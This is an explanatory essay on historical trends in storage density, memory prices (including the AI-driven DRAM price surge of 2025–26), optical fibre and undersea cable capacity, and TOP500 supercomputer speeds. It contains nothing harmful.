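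Areal density grew by roughly 30% a year before 1991, by about 60% a year from 1991 to 1997, and then by about 100% a year until the early 2000s. Between 1991 and 1997 it increased about 17-fold, which would have taken almost 11 years at the old rate, so by 1997 drives were nearly five years ahead of the earlier trend. This lead built up gradually, as each year's growth equalled 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. Even a doubling in one year equals only 2.6 years of progress at that rate, far below the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump.

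The new heads affected how fast disk capacity grew more than they increased it immediately, because a more sensitive head doesn't store extra data by itself. Engineers also had to make finer grains, fly the head lower and steer it along narrower tracks. The old heads had limited these improvements, which engineers now made gradually with each model. Prices also fell faster, by 27% a year in the 1980s and 49% a year in the 1990s.

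### The slowdown and the Thai floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-disk factories. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, disk prices had fallen exponentially for about 30 years, but after the floods they rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat until at least 2014. Some companies had planned their services around continued price cuts and struggled to offer those services at the prices they had expected. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that the floods had slowed the decline in prices, at least for the time being.

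Later prices suggest that the floods were a minor cause. A temporary loss of factories would explain a spike followed by a return to the old trend, but prices never returned to it. If they had kept falling by 38% a year from 2010, a gigabyte would have cost about a hundredth of a cent in 2024. It cost 1.5 cents, more than 150 times as much. Disk prices fell only as far in those 14 years as they would have in about three and a half years at the earlier rate.

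The timing fits a limit on density much better. The largest drives of 2010 held 750 gigabytes per platter, and Seagate's heat-assisted drives of 2024 held 3 terabytes. Capacity per platter therefore grew about 10% a year, close to the 11% yearly fall in price. Mergers may also have contributed, since they left only three disk manufacturers by 2012 and probably weakened price competition.

### Flash: more bits per cell, then more layers

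A flash cell is a transistor containing a small, insulated store of charge. Electrons in the store raise the voltage needed to switch the transistor on, and the chip reads the cell by testing that voltage. The insulation keeps the charge in place for years without power.

Manufacturers first reduced the cost by making cells smaller, as with other chips, and by storing more bits in each cell. A cell that stores $n$ bits needs $2^n$ distinguishable levels of charge. If the usable range is 6 volts (an illustrative figure), neighbouring levels are this far apart:

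| Bits per cell | Levels | Gap between levels (volts) | Extra capacity over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 | |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.86 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.19 | 25% |

Each extra bit per cell increases capacity by a smaller proportion than the one before and more than halves the margin for error. Cells with more levels are also slower to write and wear out sooner.

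Flash memory cells became less reliable as they shrank. By the early 2010s the smallest were about 15 nanometres wide and held so few electrons that losing a handful could change the stored value. Neighbouring cells had also begun to interfere with each other. Manufacturers responded by stacking cells vertically. Samsung began mass-producing 24-layer chips in 2013, and chips now have more than 300 layers. Because stacking added capacity without shrinking the cells, manufacturers could make each cell larger again, which made it practical to store three or four bits per cell.

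Stacking is cheap because most of the work is shared between layers. A factory deposits the layers one after another, then etches holes through the whole stack at once and forms a column of cells in each hole. Suppose the shared steps cost as much as depositing 100 layers. Going from 100 to 200 layers then cuts the cost per bit by 25%, and going from 200 to 400 cuts it by a further 17%. The cost per bit can't fall below the cost of depositing one layer divided by the number of bits it holds. In practice the limit is higher, because deep holes are slow to etch and hard to keep straight.

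Nobody kept a flash record comparable to McCallum's, and Stanford's series has only four approximate prices before 2016. Very roughly, a solid-state drive cost $2 to $3 per gigabyte in 2010 and 5 cents in 2023, a fall of about 26% a year. Disks remained cheaper per gigabyte throughout, so a chart of the cheapest storage at each date would never show flash, even though most people now use it. Flash replaced disks in laptops because it is faster and survives being dropped.

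### Why the DRAM capacitor resists shrinking

Robert Dennard, whose scaling rule for transistors broke down in the mid-2000s, also invented the standard DRAM cell. It has one transistor and one capacitor, which is a pair of conducting surfaces separated by a thin insulator. The capacitor is either charged or empty, and the transistor connects it to a wire called the bitline when the processor reads it. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it.

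Reading the cell spreads its charge along the bitline, which has a capacitance of its own. If $C_s$ is the capacitance of the cell and $C_b$ that of the bitline, the signal is

$$\Delta V = \frac{V}{2} \times \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_b}$$

With illustrative values of 1.1 volts, 10 femtofarads for the cell and 50 femtofarads for the bitline, a full capacitor holds about 70,000 electrons and the signal is 92 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance cuts the signal to 50 millivolts, which is harder to distinguish from noise. A transistor in a processor only has to switch a current, so it can shrink without this problem.

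Capacitance is proportional to the area of the surfaces, so engineers kept it up by building the capacitor as a tall, thin cylinder. Halving the cell's footprint makes the cylinder narrower by a factor of 1.4, and it must become taller by the same factor to keep its surface area, which doubles the ratio of height to width. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that this ratio is already approaching 100 to 1, so halving the footprint again would require about 200 to 1. A thinner insulator would also raise the capacitance, but it would leak more.

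Growth in density has slowed accordingly. Patel and colleagues estimate that density only about doubled over the past decade, compared with a roughly hundredfold increase per decade at the industry's peak. These increases are equivalent to about 7% and 58% a year. The slowdown came in stages. According to textbook figures quoted by Muehlhauser and Rieber, the capacity of a new chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

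If a finished wafer (the disc of silicon on which chips are made) costs the same as before, a 7% annual increase in density reduces the cost per gigabyte by slightly less than 7% a year. Patel and colleagues argue that DRAM prices therefore depend more on new factories and swings in demand than they used to.

### The price surge of 2025–26

Forecasters badly underestimated the surge in DRAM prices. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's rise in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to figures in Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*. In Jishnu and Ansari's *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (2026), analysts forecast that the three largest manufacturers would earn 54% to 116% more per bit of conventional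 DRAM over the whole of 2026. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that contract prices then rose 93–98% in the first quarter alone.

The table continues TrendForce's figures to the end of the year. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gives the second-quarter flash forecast, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives the figures for the last two quarters.

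| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | up 45–50% | up 33–38% |
| Q1 2026 | up 93–98% | up 55–60% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | up 58–63% (forecast) | up 70–75% (forecast) |
| Q3 2026 | up 13–18% (estimate) | up 13–18% (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast) | up 15–20% (forecast) |
| All five quarters | 5.5 to 6.6 times | 4.6 to 5.5 times |

The third quarter is the least certain for DRAM. In July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers were signalling price increases of about 30%. If those increases went through, DRAM prices would have risen 6.3 to 7.2 times in total.

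Retail prices rose about as steeply. Tom's Hardware found that a 32-gigabyte memory kit on sale for $90 in mid-2025 cost $459 a year later. Part of that fivefold rise is due to the sale, since the undiscounted price was $119.

### Why memory ran short

The main cause was AI. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. HBM moves data much faster than ordinary memory, and accelerators need this because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed. An AI server with eight accelerators contains about 1.6 terabytes of HBM and 3 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI*. A typical 2025 server without accelerators has less than one terabyte of memory in total.

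A gigabyte of HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, according to Micron, and up to four times as much according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. The vertical connections take up space on each chip, and one bad chip can spoil a whole stack. If assembly succeeds 99% of the time for each layer, for example, only about 89% of 12-layer stacks work.

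If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the memory in that AI server takes as much capacity as 7.8 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, about eight times what the typical server needs. Diverting capacity to HBM also reduces the total supply of memory. A manufacturer that moves 15% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM gets only a third as many gigabytes from those wafers, so its total output in gigabytes falls by 10%.

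Later in the surge, conventional DRAM became the bottleneck. TrendForce reports that cloud companies were shifting their spending from AI servers towards general-purpose ones as more of their work moved from training models to running them. HBM prices fell in early 2026, while conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled.

Flash became scarce partly because of the DRAM shortage. DRAM was so profitable that manufacturers converted some flash production lines to it, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026).

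In earlier decades, manufacturers could have relieved such a shortage sooner by moving to smaller cells. When density grew by 58% a year, a factory could double its output in about a year and a half without processing more wafers, but at 7% a year that takes a decade. Manufacturers now have to build new factories, and Jishnu and Ansari note that Micron's new US plants are several years from production. The physical limit on the capacitor probably made the shortage longer, though it didn't cause the surge in demand.

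### How many years of progress the rise undid

On the table's figures, conventional DRAM will end 2026 at about six times its price in the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the logarithm of that rise by the rate at which prices used to fall gives the number of years of decline it cancelled:

$$\frac{\ln 6}{0.163} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

The 0.163 is the 15% yearly fall that AI Impacts found from 2010, converted to a logarithmic rate. Using the 12% fall from its second dataset gives 14 years, and using the 36% average since 1957 gives only 4. The recent rates are more relevant here because the price had been falling slowly for 15 years when the surge began.

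TechSpot reports an analysis by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that puts memory prices back at their 2007 level, which would mean almost two decades of lost progress. How far back prices have gone depends on the type of memory. The Tom's Hardware kit costs $14 per gigabyte, which is below McCallum's price for 2010. Notebookcheck reports an August 2026 contract price of $25 for an 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type, which holds one gigabyte. That is above McCallum's 2010 price, but DDR4 is a special case because the largest manufacturers have been abandoning it. None of these comparisons adjusts for inflation, so they overstate the loss.

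### Price and production cost

The cost of making memory can't have risen anywhere near sixfold, because manufacturers were mostly using the same factories to make about the same amount of memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. Revenue per bit was therefore 4.5 times as high. That is less than the roughly fivefold rise in conventional DRAM prices over the same year, presumably because the average includes HBM.

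Memory makers' technology was still improving. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's newest process gets about 70% more bits from each wafer than the one two generations earlier, so the cost per bit falls unless a wafer costs at least 70% more. If production cost 60 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, and the cost per gigabyte hasn't changed since, then at six times the price production takes only 10 cents of each dollar. On these illustrative figures, the whole price increase is profit, and competition could in principle reverse it without any technical progress.

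Memory prices fell sharply after earlier shortages. On McCallum's list, memory stayed at roughly $30 per megabyte from 1992 to 1995, when Windows PCs needed several times as much memory as their predecessors. Manufacturers then announced about 50 new factories in two years, and Patel and colleagues report that prices fell by more than 60%. Another boom ended in 2010, and the price of one common memory product fell 46% within months. Past booms usually peaked within one or two years, but Patel and colleagues expect the current one to last longer.

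DRAM prices were still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: long-term contracts with price ceilings cover nearly half of purchases, and makers of PCs and phones can't absorb much more of an increase. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects quarterly rises of 5–10% at the start of 2027 and 0–5% by the end, with no fall in any quarter. Its forecasts imply a total rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

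At these prices, memory takes up much of the money available for computing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects the companies' total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%.

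## Communication capacity from telegraph to optical fibre

Memory prices fell faster after chips replaced magnetic cores in the 1970s. Optical fibre began to replace copper cable a few years later, and it had a larger effect on long-distance communication than chips had on memory prices. The usual measure of capacity had been doubling about every seven years, and with fibre it doubled about every year. Whether fibre also brought a sudden jump in capacity depends on which curve is fitted to the data and on some data that are missing.

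### Bit rate times distance

A signal weakens and blurs as it travels, so a cable can carry data quickly over a short stretch or more slowly over a long one. Engineers compare systems using the bandwidth–distance product, $B \times L$, where $B$ is the bit rate and $L$ is the distance the signal can travel before a repeater has to read it and send a fresh copy. A cable that carries 100 megabits a second (Mbit/s) with repeaters 10 km apart has a product of 1,000 Mbit·km/s. So does one that carries 1,000 Mbit/s with repeaters every kilometre.

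An early telegraph operator sent a few bits a second in Morse code. Coaxial cable, a wire inside a metal tube, carried 300 telephone calls at once on its first commercial link in 1940. Signal losses in the cable rise steeply at high frequencies, which limited its speed. Microwave radio, relayed between towers from 1948, needed fewer repeaters but reached only about 100 Mbit/s. The best coaxial system, which entered service in 1975, carried 274 Mbit/s but needed a repeater about every kilometre.

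| System | Bit rate (Gbit/s) | Distance (km) | Product (Gbit·km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaxial cable, 1975 | 0.274 | 1 | 0.27 |
| First commercial fibre, 1980 | 0.045 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Commercial single-mode fibre, 1987 | 1.7 | 50 | 85 |
| 16 wavelengths with amplifiers, laboratory, 1994 | 40 | 1,420 | 57,000 |
| 50 wavelengths with amplifiers, laboratory, 1999 | 500 | about 4,000 | 2.15 million |

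The two laboratory results come from Laser Focus World. Their distances are so long partly because optical amplifiers don't count as repeaters, since they strengthen the light without reading the data.

### How fibre improved

An optical fibre guides light along a thin glass core. In the 1960s glass was so impure that only a tenth of the light survived a few metres. If the loss is $\alpha$ decibels per kilometre, the fraction of light left after $L$ kilometres is $10^{-\alpha L/10}$. Researchers at the glass maker Corning got the loss down to 20 decibels per kilometre in 1970, which leaves 1% of the light after one kilometre. Two years later they reached 4 decibels, which leaves 1% after 5 km. A Japanese group reached about 0.2 in 1979, which leaves 1% after 100 km. The loss has hardly fallen since, and most of what remains comes from the glass itself scattering light.

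The next gain came from narrower cores. In a core 50 micrometres wide, light can take many paths of different lengths, so a short pulse spreads out and overlaps the next one. A core less than about 10 micrometres wide allows only one path, or mode. Commercial systems with these single-mode fibres reached 85 Gbit·km/s by 1987, about 190 times as much as the first commercial fibre seven years earlier, an increase that would have taken half a century at the pre-fibre pace.

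Until about 1990, repeaters turned the light into an electrical signal and back. The erbium-doped amplifier replaced many of them with a length of fibre containing erbium atoms. A laser feeds energy into the atoms, and passing light makes them release it as more light of the same wavelength. One amplifier can strengthen many wavelengths at once, so sending separate data streams on different wavelengths no longer required a repeater for each stream. In laboratory tests, the capacity of one fibre rose about 400-fold in six years, to a terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second in 1996. At a doubling every year, that rise would have taken 8.6 years, so the burst put fibre less than three years ahead of its trend.

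Early systems switched the light on and off, which conveys one bit at a time. Coherent receivers, on sale by about 2010, measure the light wave's strength and its phase (where the wave is in its cycle). A signal that can take 16 combinations of strength and phase conveys four bits at once, and one that can take 256 conveys eight. Sending separate signals in the light's two polarisations doubles the number of bits. The number of bits sent per second in each hertz of bandwidth rose from under 0.8 in 1990s systems to nearly 10 in laboratory tests by 2010.

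*Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) estimates that these advances together increased the capacity of one fibre about tenfold every four years.

### The limit on one core

The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum error-free rate:

$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

$C$ is the rate in bits per second, $W$ is the range of frequencies in hertz, and $S/N$ is the signal power divided by the noise power. On a simple channel, engineers can always raise the rate by sending a stronger signal, but each doubling of a strong signal's power adds only about one bit per second per hertz.

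Fibre doesn't allow this, because intense light changes how the glass bends light, and the signals then distort one another. A common approximation is

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{P}{A + \eta P^3}$$

where $P$ is the power of the signal, $A$ the noise from the amplifiers and $\eta$ the strength of the distortion. The ratio peaks when the distortion is half as large as the amplifier noise. Doubling the power from there makes the ratio 40% worse.

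The frequency range is limited too. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* puts the widest usable range at about 50 terahertz (THz), because glass loses too much light at other wavelengths. For a 1,000 km link, one calculation gives a peak of 16 bits per second per hertz over both polarisations, or 200 terabits per second (Tb/s) over the 12.5 THz where losses are lowest.

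Published limits on optical fibre capacity differ mostly because they are based on different frequency ranges. An engineer on a Chinese research team, quoted in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), puts the limit for a commercial single-core fibre at about 100 Tb/s. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) gave a limit of about 250 Tb/s in 2025, although experimenters had reached 402 Tb/s in 2024 by using more of the spectrum.

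The record for a standard fibre is now 450 Tb/s, according to NICT's *World Record* (2026). The team sent the signal through 39 km of fibre already installed in London, using 42.4 THz where commercial systems use up to about 10. The gain over the 402 Tb/s of 2024 is 12%, or about 6% a year, and all of it came from a wider frequency range. That range now covers 85% of the 50 THz maximum, so this source of growth is nearly used up. Sending 16 bits per second per hertz over all 50 THz would give 800 Tb/s, less than twice the record. (Short links can do somewhat better than that, since less noise and distortion build up.)

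### More cores in one fibre

Engineers can get past the limit by giving the light more paths. A multicore fibre has several cores inside one strand of glass. Cores that are far apart work like separate fibres, but light leaks between cores that are close together, so the receiver has to separate their signals mathematically. A wider core can also carry several modes, which the receiver separates in the same way.

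| Experiment | Cores | Capacity (Tb/s) | Distance (km) | Product (exabit·km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed fibre, London, 2026 | 1 | 450 | 39 | 0.02 |
| Real-time test, China, 2026 | 24 | 3,200 | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| Three modes per core, 2023 | 38 | 22,900 | 13 | 0.30 |
| Earlier long-distance record | 4 | 138 | 12,345 | 1.70 |
| Closely packed cores, 2025 | 19 | 1,020 | 1,808 | 1.86 |

An exabit is a billion gigabits. The 2023 result is from NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023), and the last two rows are from NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025).

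The Chinese result, which TechSpot's *Researchers set a real-time fiber record* (2026) also covers, is a seventh of the highest total but closer to a working system. The team counted traffic in both directions and used commercial transceivers that decoded the data as it arrived. In the 2023 experiment, researchers recorded the signals from one core at a time, decoded them afterwards and added up the results. The London figure is an estimate of what ideal error correction would deliver.

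Progress has slowed even with the extra cores. The 2025 product of 1.86 exabit·km/s is about 865 times the 1999 record, a growth rate of 30% a year. That is a doubling every 2.7 years, compared with every year from 1975 to 2000. Adding cores also costs more than improving the receiver, because each core needs its own signals and equipment to send and receive them.

### Whether fibre was a level jump

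AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked for jumps in three records: the bandwidth–distance product of all technologies from 1840 to 2015, the same product for fibre alone from 1975 to 2000, and the capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in any of them. In 2023, AI Impacts added a note that the page contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks probably don't affect this conclusion.

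This is weak evidence of smoothness for the two later records, because a ten-year jump on a trend that doubles every year is a factor of about 1,000.

AI Impacts took the first record from a chart by the optics researcher Govind Agrawal, who drew two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, meeting around 1977. Compared with an extension of the first line, which rises about 11% a year, fibre was about 17 times better than expected, a jump of 27 years' progress. The next two or three developments may also count as jumps, depending on where one trend ends and another begins. But AI Impacts found that a double exponential curve fitted the whole record well, and it preferred to use that as the trend. No development arrived more than ten years ahead of that curve.

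The case for the double exponential isn't very strong. AI Impacts took the logarithm of the data and found that it grew exponentially, but the result of that test depends on the units. If the data are measured in gigabits instead of bits, the early values are below one, so their logarithms are negative and can't follow an exponential. AI Impacts also treated fibre's record as a plain exponential, but under a double exponential its growth rate should have kept rising.

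A better argument against the jump is that the chart leaves out minor improvements. AI Impacts suspected that it omits the best coaxial cables and the worst fibres, which would exaggerate the gap between them. The coaxial system of 1975 scored 274 Mbit·km/s and the first commercial fibre up to 450, a ratio of 1.64. At 11% a year, that gain is worth

$$\frac{\ln(1.64)}{\ln(1.11)} \approx 4.8 \text{ years}$$

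AI Impacts rounds the ratio up to two, or about six years of progress. Neither figure is adjusted for the time between the two systems. The fibre went on sale in 1980, five years after the coaxial system, so it arrived almost exactly when the earlier trend implied it would.

The first fibre may have been a step back from microwave. A 100 Mbit/s radio link matches its score with towers only 4.5 km apart, and towers were usually tens of kilometres apart. Fibre had other attractions, since a company can add fibres to a cable but has to share the radio spectrum. The best coaxial system was six times as fast as the first 45 Mbit/s fibre systems, although a history published by Optica, the optics society, describes those fibre systems as orders of magnitude faster than the cable systems then in use.

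So fibre seems to have greatly increased the rate of improvement without causing a jump in level. It started near or below the existing frontier and then improved more than six times as fast. This conclusion doesn't require a double exponential and also fits Agrawal's two straight lines. Nagy and colleagues studied a longer bandwidth series that also grew faster than exponentially, but that series doesn't show whether the growth rate rose abruptly or gradually either.

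### Capacity and delay

The telegraph shows how much the apparent smoothness of progress can depend on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates how fast a 140-character message could cross the ocean. Until 1858 it had to go by ship, and ships had been getting faster very slowly. The first telegraph cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. It failed after six weeks, and its permanent replacement in 1866 was a further jump of 1,335 years.

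In capacity, the first cable was probably far worse than the mail. Queen Victoria's message of about 100 words took more than 16 hours to send, or roughly 0.04 bits a second. A ship that carried 10,000 letters of 2,000 characters each across in ten days (an illustrative load) would have averaged more than 100 bits a second. The delay for a message is roughly

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{signal speed}} + \frac{\text{message length}}{\text{bit rate}}$$

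The telegraph nearly eliminated a message's travel time, which had been more than a week, and its low bit rate added little delay to short messages.

Fibre, by contrast, made the second term negligible for most messages but couldn't improve the first, because light in glass travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum. Crossing 7,000 km takes about 33 milliseconds however many bits the cable carries. Hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air, could remove most of the slowdown caused by glass. TechRadar's *Forget broadband buffering* reports a Chinese test that sent 64 Tb/s over 626 miles with 30% less delay. Since no cable can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum, delay can't fall again by anything like as much as it did in 1858.

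### The transatlantic boom and plateau

Companies lay ocean cables in bursts, so the capacity of the best cable rises less evenly than the technology.

| Transatlantic cable | Year | Capacity (Tb/s) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-8 | 1988 | 0.00028 | |
| TAT-12 | 1995 | 0.005 | 1.7 years |
| AC-1 | 1998 | 0.08 | 0.8 years |
| VSNL Transatlantic | 2001 | 2.56 | 0.6 years |
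| Petal (planned) | 2029 | 1,000 | 3.3 years |

AI Impacts found unusually fast growth from 1996 to 2001, followed by about 15 years of stagnation, and suggests that the dot-com investment boom caused both. New long-haul carriers entered the market in the late 1990s expecting internet traffic to soar, while amplifiers and multiple wavelengths were greatly increasing the capacity of each new cable. By 2001 demand was growing more slowly, competition had reduced profits and there was a glut of fibre, so few companies had reason to pay for another cable.

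Technical progress continued during the plateau. A fibre pair (one fibre for each direction) laid in the early 2000s to carry about 0.5 Tb/s can now carry about 2 Tb/s with newer equipment at its ends. Owners could therefore add capacity without laying more cable, and a chart of new cables doesn't show these upgrades.

Over the long run, the boom and the plateau roughly cancelled out. By 2001 the best cable was about nine years ahead of the trend from 1988 to 1995, just under the threshold for a moderate jump. If capacity had kept growing at that earlier pace, it would have reached 1,000 Tb/s around 2025, four years before Petal is due. The trend is based on only two early cables, but the calculation illustrates how a boom can bring progress forward without raising capacity in the long run.

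Another wave of cable construction is under way. Petal will connect France and the United States, and other planned transatlantic cables include a 320 Tb/s cable from Amazon's cloud business and a 500 Tb/s cable from the network operator EXA (Jackson, 2026, *New 500Tbps EXA Meridian subsea fibre cable to be built*). According to Baldock (2026), in *EXA Infrastructure to build new transatlantic cable EXA Meridian*, EXA's cable will be the first in a decade to be built across the Atlantic by a single operator.

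Much of the recent growth comes from adding fibres. According to Capacity Media's *Facebook taps NEC for EU-US subsea cable*, undersea cables had at most 16 fibre pairs until the manufacturer NEC developed a 24-pair design that can carry half a petabit (500 terabits) per second. More fibres also make better use of the limited electricity that a cable can deliver to its amplifiers. If the signal in one fibre is 100 times as strong as the noise, splitting the same optical power between two such fibres halves the ratio in each, but by Shannon's formula the two together have 70% more capacity than the single fibre.

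Petal goes a step further. Its builders at Meta, Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell (2026), in *Inside Petal*, describe it as the first cable to offer a petabit per second across an ocean. As Live Science's *Meta's 4,300-mile-long internet cable will shuttle data along the ocean floor* explains, each strand has two cores that carry data in opposite directions, so it does the work of an ordinary pair. The cable's 24 pairs of strands are then equivalent to 48 ordinary pairs, at about 21 Tb/s each. Candle, a 24-pair cable in Asia that Meta (2025) plans to open in 2028, will carry 570 Tb/s, or about 24 Tb/s per pair. Petal's higher total therefore comes entirely from the extra cores. (Candle also contradicts Cooter (2026), in *Meta floats project to lay first petabit submarine fiberoptic cable*, where Petal has twice the capacity of any other cable built or planned.)

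### What bandwidth costs users

As with transistors on a chip, higher capacity makes bandwidth cheaper only if the cost of the cable rises more slowly than its capacity. If Petal's second core adds 30% to the cost of the whole cable (an illustrative figure), each unit of capacity becomes 35% cheaper. Usage matters just as much, because a cable costs nearly as much to run empty as full. At 20% use, the cost per terabit sold is nearly five times what it is at full use. Prices can still fall below that cost for a while during a glut, because the owners have already paid for the cable.

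Current market prices are harder to find than capacities. The research firm TeleGeography sells its price data to subscribers, and it rejects as a myth the idea that prices will one day be the same on every route. Many of the largest users don't buy at market prices. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that content providers, including the big cloud and AI companies, accounted for 75% of international bandwidth use in 2025. Companies that own cables, such as Meta, pay to build them instead of paying a carrier's price.

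Mauldin expects international bandwidth use to grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, or about 8.6-fold. The capacity of the best transatlantic cable will also have grown by about 24% a year between 2001 and 2029. If that pace continues, laying new cables at a steady rate could roughly keep up with demand, but prices would fall for users only if the cost of each cable grew by less than 24% a year.

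## The speed of the largest supercomputers

The largest supercomputers have become faster because each dollar buys more computing and because buyers have spent more, which lets builders add chips. The usual source for their speeds is the TOP500, a list of the fastest known supercomputers that researchers have published every June and November since 1993. In the list's first 33 years, the record speed rose about 37-million-fold, or 70% a year, but most of that growth came in the first two decades.

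### What the list measures

TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022, *Reinventing High Performance Computing*). The test, called Linpack, requires 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits. Solving $n$ equations takes roughly $2n^3/3$ FLOP, and operators divide this number by the run time to get the machine's speed. China's LineShine, the current leader, would need about 40 minutes to solve 20 million equations, while the top machine in June 1993 would have needed about 2,800 years.

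Linpack gives a favorable picture of large machines because it reuses each number many times. A second test, HPCG, uses equations with only a few unknowns each, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine leads on both tests, with 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack but only 22 petaflop/s on HPCG. An exaflop/s is a billion billion FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Japan's Fugaku reached 16 petaflop/s on HPCG in 2020. Since then the Linpack record has risen fivefold and the HPCG record by 38%.

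TOP500 also adds up the speeds of all 500 machines. This sum grows more smoothly than the record, which stays flat until someone builds a faster machine and then jumps. If the record holder supplies a tenth of the sum and a machine five times as fast joins the list, the record rises by 400% and the sum by about 50%. While China's Tianhe-2 held the record at 33.9 petaflop/s from 2013 to 2016, the sum nearly doubled. But the sum still depends heavily on a few machines. The top five supplied 39% of it in June 2026, and LineShine alone accounted for almost three fifths of the increase since the previous list.

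### More chips or faster chips

A machine's Linpack speed is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{speed} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{efficiency}$$

Efficiency is the share of peak speed that the machine achieves on the test.

| Record holder | Chips | Peak per chip (billion FLOP/s) | Efficiency | Speed (billion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | 1,024 | 0.128 | 46% | 59.7 |
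| BlueGene/L, November 2006 | 65,536 | 5.6 | 76% | 280,600 |
| LineShine, June 2026 | 45,360 | 60,300 | 80% | 2.2 billion |

In the CM-5 row, each processing node counts as one chip. Between 1993 and 2006 the number of chips rose 64-fold, speed per chip 44-fold and efficiency 1.7-fold. Since 2006 the number of chips has fallen by about a third, while speed per chip has risen almost 11,000-fold.

Very little of that last gain came from clock speed. BlueGene/L's chip had two cores running at 0.7 GHz, each doing four operations per clock cycle. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, reports that LineShine's chip has 304 cores running at 1.55 GHz. Its quoted peak implies 128 operations per core per cycle. More cores therefore contributed a factor of 152, wider arithmetic circuits a factor of 32 and the faster clock a factor of only 2.2. The newer chip is also much bigger and uses 690 watts, while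 BlueGene/L used about 22 watts per chip, even counting the rest of the machine's power.

The split depends on the designer's choices as well as on technology. Fugaku has about 159,000 chips, each about an eighteenth as fast as LineShine's. America's El Capitan, in second place, has nearly the same number of chips as LineShine and a 3% higher peak speed. LineShine is ahead because it reaches 80% of its peak on Linpack, compared with 64% for El Capitan. On a version of the test that allows lower-precision numbers, El Capitan is twice as fast as LineShine.

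### When growth slowed

The slowdown appeared first at the bottom of the list. In 2014 the list's compilers reported that the machine in 500th place had improved by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, but by only 55% a year since. A few very large machines had kept the combined speed of all 500 growing at its earlier rate until mid-2013. The record itself shows no slowdown before mid-2013.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
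|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 1993–2006 | 88% |
| Fastest machine | 2006–2013 | 107% |
| Fastest machine | 2013–2026 | 38% |
| 500th machine | 1994–2008 | 90% |
| 500th machine | 2020–2026 | 13% |
| Sum of all 500 | 2020–2026 | 42% |

In July 2015, The Next Platform (2015) reported that the TOP500 list's growth over the previous two years was the slowest ever. Five years later, TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve". The combined performance of its 500 systems was 2.43 exaflop/s, up only 9% in six months.

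In June 2026, LineShine's arrival helped raise the combined performance of the TOP500 list by 25%, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s. In November the top ten didn't change, and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Combined performance rose by 4.4% to 19.57 exaflop/s, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) reports. Over the full year it grew by 31%, which is a better guide to the trend than either half-year figure.

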